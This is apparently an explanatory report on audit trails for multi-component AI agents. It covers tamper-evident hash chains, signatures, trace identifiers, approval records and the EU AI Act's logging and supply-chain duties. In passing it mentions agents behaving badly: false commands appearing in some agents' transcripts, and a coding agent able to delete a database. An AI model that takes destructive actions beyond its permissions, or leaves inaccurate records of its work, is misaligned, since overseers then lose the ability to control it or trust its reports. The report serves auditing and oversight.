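| 1 | Agent requests a refund of €900 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Manager refuses it | 7be0 | 19f3 |
| 3 | Agent pays the refund | c95d | 52d8 |

If the employee changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 19f3, while the log still contains 7be0. If the employee replaces that hash too, the third hash, c95d, no longer matches, because it covered 7be0. But the employee can also replace c95d with 52d8. The chain is then consistent, and nothing in it reveals the edit. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do this.

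Digital signatures make it harder to rewrite a log undetected. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key can't produce valid signatures for rewritten entries, but the company can if it controls the key. Signatures therefore protect the log from intruders and most employees, but not from a dishonest operator. Aegis chains and signs its records, yet whoever runs it and holds its key could still rewrite them.

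To guard against the operator, someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. That hash is enough because it depends on every earlier entry. If the company had sent c95d to an outside auditor before the edit, the auditor would notice that the rewritten chain ends in 52d8 instead. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the entries. But if the company sends one every hour, entries written since the last one remain unprotected.

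An outside copy is also necessary to detect entries missing from the end of a log. If the employee deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. Replaying the chain can't show how many entries there should be, so Ojewale and colleagues go too far when they write that it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Their design allows for outside timestamping services, which would solve the problem if a company used one.

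None of these techniques proves that a component recorded an event, or that an entry was true when the component wrote it. If Copilot's faulty log had been a hash chain with outside copies, it would have preserved the incomplete entries. A signature added afterwards would have protected the false commands in some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts from later changes.

The links in a trace can be false too. `traceparent` contains no signature, and W3C warns that an attacker could forge identical trace IDs to make monitoring data unusable. The client and server names in an MCP message are self-reported, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers advise against relying on them for security decisions. An auditor should therefore compare a disputed trace with the credentials that each service checked.

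### Recording approvals next to technical events

Even an accurate trace would not show whether a manager had authorised the refund unless some component recorded the decision. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping such decisions in the same chained log as technical events. They define three kinds: approvals, waivers that permit an exception for a limited time or purpose, and attestations, such as a statement that a dataset is properly licensed. Each entry names the person responsible, gives the reason, and identifies the model, dataset or deployment concerned. It can also set conditions, such as limiting a chatbot to certain customers.

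The main example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version the customer used, what instructions the model had, and who approved that set-up. These facts are often scattered across engineering tools, settings files and emails. In the proposed log, an auditor could filter the entries for one deployment and read them in order. The shared format also lets software check some rules, such as a requirement that an approval come before every release.

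The design works better for approving a system than for approving a single action. Its common fields identify a model, a dataset and a deployment, but not a task or a tool call. An auditor could learn who approved the release of the furniture company's assistant but not who approved one email to a customer. A company could put the email's trace ID and span ID in the free-form "details" field of an approval entry. The entry would then identify which email a manager approved, even if the manager approved six that morning.

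The approval entry also needs reliable evidence of who made it. In the prototype, a person types the name of the decision's owner at a prompt, and the hash chain protects whatever name they typed. A signature made with each manager's own key would be better evidence. Ojewale and colleagues mention signatures for each writer as an option for stronger deployments.

The prototype is a small Python library that shows the parts can work together. Ojewale and colleagues claim that it adds only modest overhead, but they report no measurements and did not test whether auditors reach better conclusions with it. They caution that a log can show the order of events without showing that one caused another. The mortgage log might show that the chatbot's instructions had changed a day before the complaint, but the bank would still need to investigate whether the change caused the bad advice.

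### What a survey of agent systems found missing

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on execution provenance, a structured record of an agent's run and the relations between its parts. It distinguishes information that influenced an agent's decision from information that supported it. For example, an outdated address in the agent's memory might cause it to change a customer's record without justifying the change. An ordinary trace usually records neither relation.

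They report three gaps. Few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking safety and diagnosing failures. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain from sources to final action. The works also contain little about tamper-evident logs. Nian and colleagues had likewise found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected their records from undetected changes.

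The survey is more useful as a guide to research than to practice. Wang and colleagues started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions, so they may have missed research outside that network. No independent second reader checked their classifications, and 17 of the 71 works had not passed peer review. Their finding about tamper-evident logs concerns what researchers report, and commercial products may protect their logs in ways that no published paper describes.

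### Storage, privacy and deletion

The space a log needs depends mainly on how much text it keeps. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. If every step adds 5 kB of text, recording the model's full input at each of 20 steps takes 1,050 kB, although the conversation contains only 100 kB. A company can save most of that space by storing each new piece of text once and referring to it later. Searching the records is a separate problem. Ojewale and colleagues expect long-running systems to produce millions of them, which people could not review without software that summarises them and picks out likely violations.

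Detailed logs also create privacy risks. A full record of the office assistant's work would contain customers' letters, credit notes and addresses, and a minute-by-minute account of what Maria did that day. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a company might use such logs to monitor its workers. They recommend storing less text, removing sensitive parts, and recording who has viewed the log. W3C forbids personal information in the `traceparent` line, but the line can still reveal information by linking two requests that a service would otherwise treat as unrelated.

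A log can store a hash of a message instead of the message, as Ojewale and colleagues' prototype does for requests to a model and its responses. If someone later produces the message, an auditor can check it against the hash. A hash does little to hide a short or predictable message, such as a phone number, because anyone who sees the hash can hash every possible number and compare the results. Adding a random value to the message before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value as private as the message.

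Storing the text separately also helps when a customer asks the company to delete their data. Removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain would break it. If the chain contains only hashes, the company can delete the text and the random value, and the rest of the log will still pass verification. But nobody can then recover the text from its hash.

Each component may keep its records for a different length of time, so a trace stays complete only until the first component deletes its part. On Railway's cheapest plans, for example, the record of the final step would last only 48 hours. The law may require some systems to keep records for a minimum period.

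### Traces that cross company boundaries

Companies have reasons to end a trace at the edge of their own systems. Trace identifiers could help an outside service work out how its customer's requests are related, and a supplier's full spans might reveal its prompts, its other suppliers or its customers' data. W3C lets a service start a new trace when it receives or sends a request, and suggests that a company might do so only for certain exchanges with outside services. But it asks vendors to keep restarts rare, because each one makes the records harder to join.

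A company that restarts the trace can keep a private entry with the old and new trace IDs. Outsiders then learn nothing from the new ID, but an auditor with access to that entry can still connect the two halves of the trace. The auditor also needs access to both companies' logs, and the private entry has to last as long as those logs.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a way for companies to share even less. A supplier publishes a signed pointer with the location and number of an entry in its own log, and adds a few harmless facts such as the model version and hashes of the files involved. Suppose the developer of the mail plugin returned such a pointer, with a hash of the full log entry, for every message the plugin sent. The furniture company would store the pointer next to its own trace ID. If a customer complained, an auditor could ask the developer for that one entry and use the hash to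 check that nobody had altered it since. The developer would not have to reveal any other customer's messages.

Ojewale and colleagues describe another option, in which several suppliers send their entries to a shared log run by a neutral party. The auditor would not have to ask each supplier in turn, but the neutral party would have to be trustworthy and somebody would have to pay for the log.

Both arrangements depend on agreements made before anything goes wrong. The mail plugin's developer has to create the pointers, keep the entries they point to, and accept a duty to show those entries to an auditor. Without that duty, the pointer proves only that an entry once existed, and the developer can refuse to produce it or may already have deleted it.

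## The EU AI Act: dividing legal duties along the supply chain

Companies that have not agreed to keep records for an auditor may still have to do so by law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties among the companies in a supply chain by role. Its logging rules cover only high-risk systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

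### Four roles in one credit decision

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications. An integrator built the agent and sells it under its own name. The agent runs on another company's language model, and a data firm's plugin supplies applicants' payment histories.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions that determine who has which duties. The integrator is the provider of the system because it developed the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The language model's maker is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' systems. The Act does not define a role for the data firm, which supplies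 a component, and refers to such companies only as third parties that supply tools, services, components or processes.

These roles can change. Under Article 25, the bank would become the provider if it put its own name on the agent or substantially modified it. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The bank would also become the provider if it used a general office assistant to assess borrowers.

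The original provider then has to help the new one. The Omnibus specifies that this includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a term would have a provider's duties without a right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

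### What the agent has to log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the credit agent, so the integrator has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, approvals, delegation chains or shared identifiers, and it does not require a tamper-evident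 log. An integrator could therefore argue in good faith that its log meets the legal standard even if the log lacks a field an auditor needs.

Many composed systems fall outside these rules. The furniture company's office assistant is not high-risk merely because it can leak a credit note, and neither is a coding agent merely because it can delete a database. The Act also excludes pre-market testing of models and systems, except testing in real-world conditions.

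### Who records, keeps and hands over what

The table shows the main duties in the bank example once the high-risk rules apply.

| Company | Must record | Must keep | Must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator (provider) | Must build the agent so that it logs relevant events | Logs under its control, for at least six months; technical documentation, for ten years | Instructions to the bank for collecting and reading the logs; logs under its control to an authority that gives reasons for its request |
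| Bank (deployer) | No separate duty to design a log, but must monitor the agent | Logs under its control, as part of the records that financial law requires | Warnings about risks and serious incidents, to the integrator and the authorities |
| Model company | Nothing about individual requests | Up-to-date technical documentation of the model | Information on the model's capabilities and limits, to companies that build on it; whatever its agreement with the integrator specifies |
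| Data firm (component supplier) | Only what its agreement specifies | Only what its agreement specifies | Information, technical access and help specified in its agreement |

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. A loan can run for decades, but after only a year an authority might find complete documentation of how the integrator designed the agent and no integrator's log of how it handled a particular applicant. Financial law may require the bank to keep its copy longer.

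Article 53 requires the model company to give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. This information describes the model in general, so it would help the integrator choose suitable tests but would not show the model's input or output when it assessed a particular borrower.

Supervision is also split between the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which would generally supervise this bank and integrator. An authority investigating the bank's agent may therefore need help from another to learn about the model. If the integrator and the model company belonged to the same corporate group, the Commission's AI Office would, with some exceptions, supervise the agent as well.

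### Records under nobody's duty

Both retention duties apply only to logs "under their control", and the Act does not define control. A log on the integrator's own server clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether an entry qualifies if the integrator can view it on a supplier's website for 30 days before the supplier deletes it, so the integrator might have to download the entry or pay for longer storage.

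Suppose the bank refuses a loan in March 2028, and in June the applicant complains that the decision relied on another person's debts. The bank has the application and the refusal. The integrator has the tool call, which contained the applicant's name and date of birth, and the payment history that came back, which contains no name. Only the data firm recorded whose file it had matched, and it deleted that entry after 30 days.

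The bank and the integrator kept every log they controlled, and the Act did not require the data firm to keep its own. Yet an auditor cannot tell whether the agent judged the right person. A record the auditor needs can therefore fall outside everyone's duty to keep logs. Data protection law might still require the data firm to account for its match, since the Act leaves that law in place.

There is a good argument that the Act nevertheless leaves no ownership gap here. Only the duties to keep logs depend on control. The Article 12 duty to design a system that can log relevant events does not, and mistaken identity is an obvious risk in a credit system. On this reading, the integrator should have made the plugin return an identifier for the matched file and logged it. If it did not, the record is missing because the integrator broke the law.

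This argument holds for anything the plugin could have returned with its answer. It is weaker for facts the integrator had no reason to expect to need, such as an overnight fault in the data firm's matching software. Even where the argument holds, it identifies a responsible company but does not restore the record.

### What an integrator can demand from suppliers

The integrator can get such information through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires it to have with each supplier. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. It could require the data firm to keep its matching records for a year and produce them after a complaint. But Article 25(4) does not mention logs, so the parties have to think of adding this requirement themselves. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

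The Omnibus makes breaches of this paragraph punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the penalty may not apply to every supplier. The new provision covers "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A data firm that supplies only a plugin is none of these. Read literally, the rule would let an authority fine the integrator for a missing agreement but not the data firm that refused to sign one.

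Suppliers of free and open-source components do not need an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The effect of this exemption depends on who runs the component. If the integrator downloads an open-source plugin and runs it on its own server, it controls the logs and can add any field it likes. If the plugin's developer runs it as a free public service, the logs stay with the developer, who may have no duty to keep them or to help. The integrator would still have to meet Article 12, so it might have to choose a different plugin. Publishing the agent as open source would not exempt the integrator from the high-risk rules.

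Article 53 exempts the providers of many open-source models from supplying documentation to integrators, but Article 25(4) still appears to require a written agreement between provider and integrator when such a model becomes part of a high-risk system. An organisation that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know who has built a credit agent on it. The Act does not specify whether the model's public licence could serve as the agreement.

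### How the Commission and scholars read the rules

The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the rules on logging and supply chains. In its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised separate guidance during 2026 on provider and deployer obligations, responsibilities along the value chain, and substantial modification. These documents could settle what "control" means and when adding a plugin makes a bank a provider.

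The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which explain which systems are high-risk, appeared in May, although they were due on 2 February (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The Commission accepted comments until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, considers the passage on modular systems, in which several components jointly influence a decision, one of the more useful in practice. He also warns that a classification can have consequences along the value chain when another company modifies or rebrands a system. The draft helps a company find out whether it needs a log, but it is about classification rather than what the log should contain.

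*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, disputes the narrow reading of Article 12. It argues that when people and AI systems share high-risk work, a log of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors does not satisfy the article. It also argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the bank, such a log might show that a loan officer accepted the agent's recommendation but not whether she had looked at the evidence.

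This is sound advice for an integrator but a demanding reading of the law. The Act requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A bank could reasonably argue that legislators would have required the same for credit decisions if they had wanted it. But the general wording of Article 12 refers to a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which might well require more for a loan than for a low-stakes task.

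Davis and colleagues, citing Ebers and Penagos, say it remains unclear when an integrator's changes become significant enough to trigger legal duties. They also say that no governance mandate specifies how responsibilities, information and access should pass down the supply chain. This criticism is overstated for high-risk systems, because Articles 25 and 53 create such duties. It is fairer when applied to the content of agreements between companies in the supply chain, which the Act mostly leaves to them.

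### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards could turn Article 12's general wording into a list of fields to log. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. Following these standards is voluntary, but authorities presume that a system that meets one complies with the Act. A company that uses another method has to show that it is good enough.

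Two standards projects deal directly with AI system logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is European and also covers transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025. In July 2026 the European Union cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An integrator designing a log before the standards are final has to work from the text of Article 12 and may need to add fields later.

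A finished standard would help more with gaps in record-keeping inside one company's system than with gaps between companies. The integrator could copy the standard's fields into its contract with the data firm, but the standard would not by itself oblige the data firm to keep any records.

### Two voluntary schemes with different starting points

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives the company in the middle of the chain a larger role. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) explains how to audit companies that combine models and other services into a working platform, as the integrator does in the bank example.

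Under these guidelines, the integrator has to coordinate audits across its suppliers, and auditors check whether it has arranged for the companies to share evidence. An annual independent assessment should cover the whole workflow, including connected models and services from other companies. Auditors should confirm that the integrator systematically collects logs from the cloud, the gateway and the orchestrator, and that it keeps the evidence in a traceable format. They should also establish which company must comply with each legal rule, and check that contracts pass obligations on to subcontractors.

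This voluntary guideline addresses linking and ownership gaps more directly than the Act, under which each party could keep its own logs without anyone having to combine them. But the integrator can share only the evidence its suppliers give it, and the guideline does not force the data firm to cooperate.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is also voluntary, and it starts with the organisation that deploys agents, whether it built or bought them. That organisation should limit what its agents can do, keep people accountable for them, and allocate responsibilities among its own staff and outside parties such as model developers and tool suppliers. In the example, the bank would therefore take the lead. The applicant knows the bank and can complain to it, but the bank has no direct contract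 with the data firm and would have to work through the integrator.

### What binds companies now

In October 2026, the model company is the only one of the four with duties already in force under the provisions discussed here.

| Rule | Applies from | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53, for models new to the market since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Binding; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
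| Article 53, for older models | 2 August 2027 | Pending |
| Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26, for credit assessment and other listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Pending |
| The same articles, for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Pending |

Whether the high-risk rules apply also depends on when a system first goes on the market. If the integrator lawfully launches its credit agent in November 2027, the rules will apply to that agent only after a significant change in its design. Until then, the Act does not require the integrator or the bank to keep the agent's logs. The Omnibus explains that this exemption covers a type of system and not just individual copies, so the integrator could still sell the same agent to other banks in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank has no such deadline.

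A company could therefore delay the logging duties by launching early and leaving the design unchanged. That may be difficult with an agent, because suppliers regularly replace their models and plugins. The integrator would have to decide whether moving to a new language model counts as a significant change in design, and it would have a commercial reason to decide that it does not.
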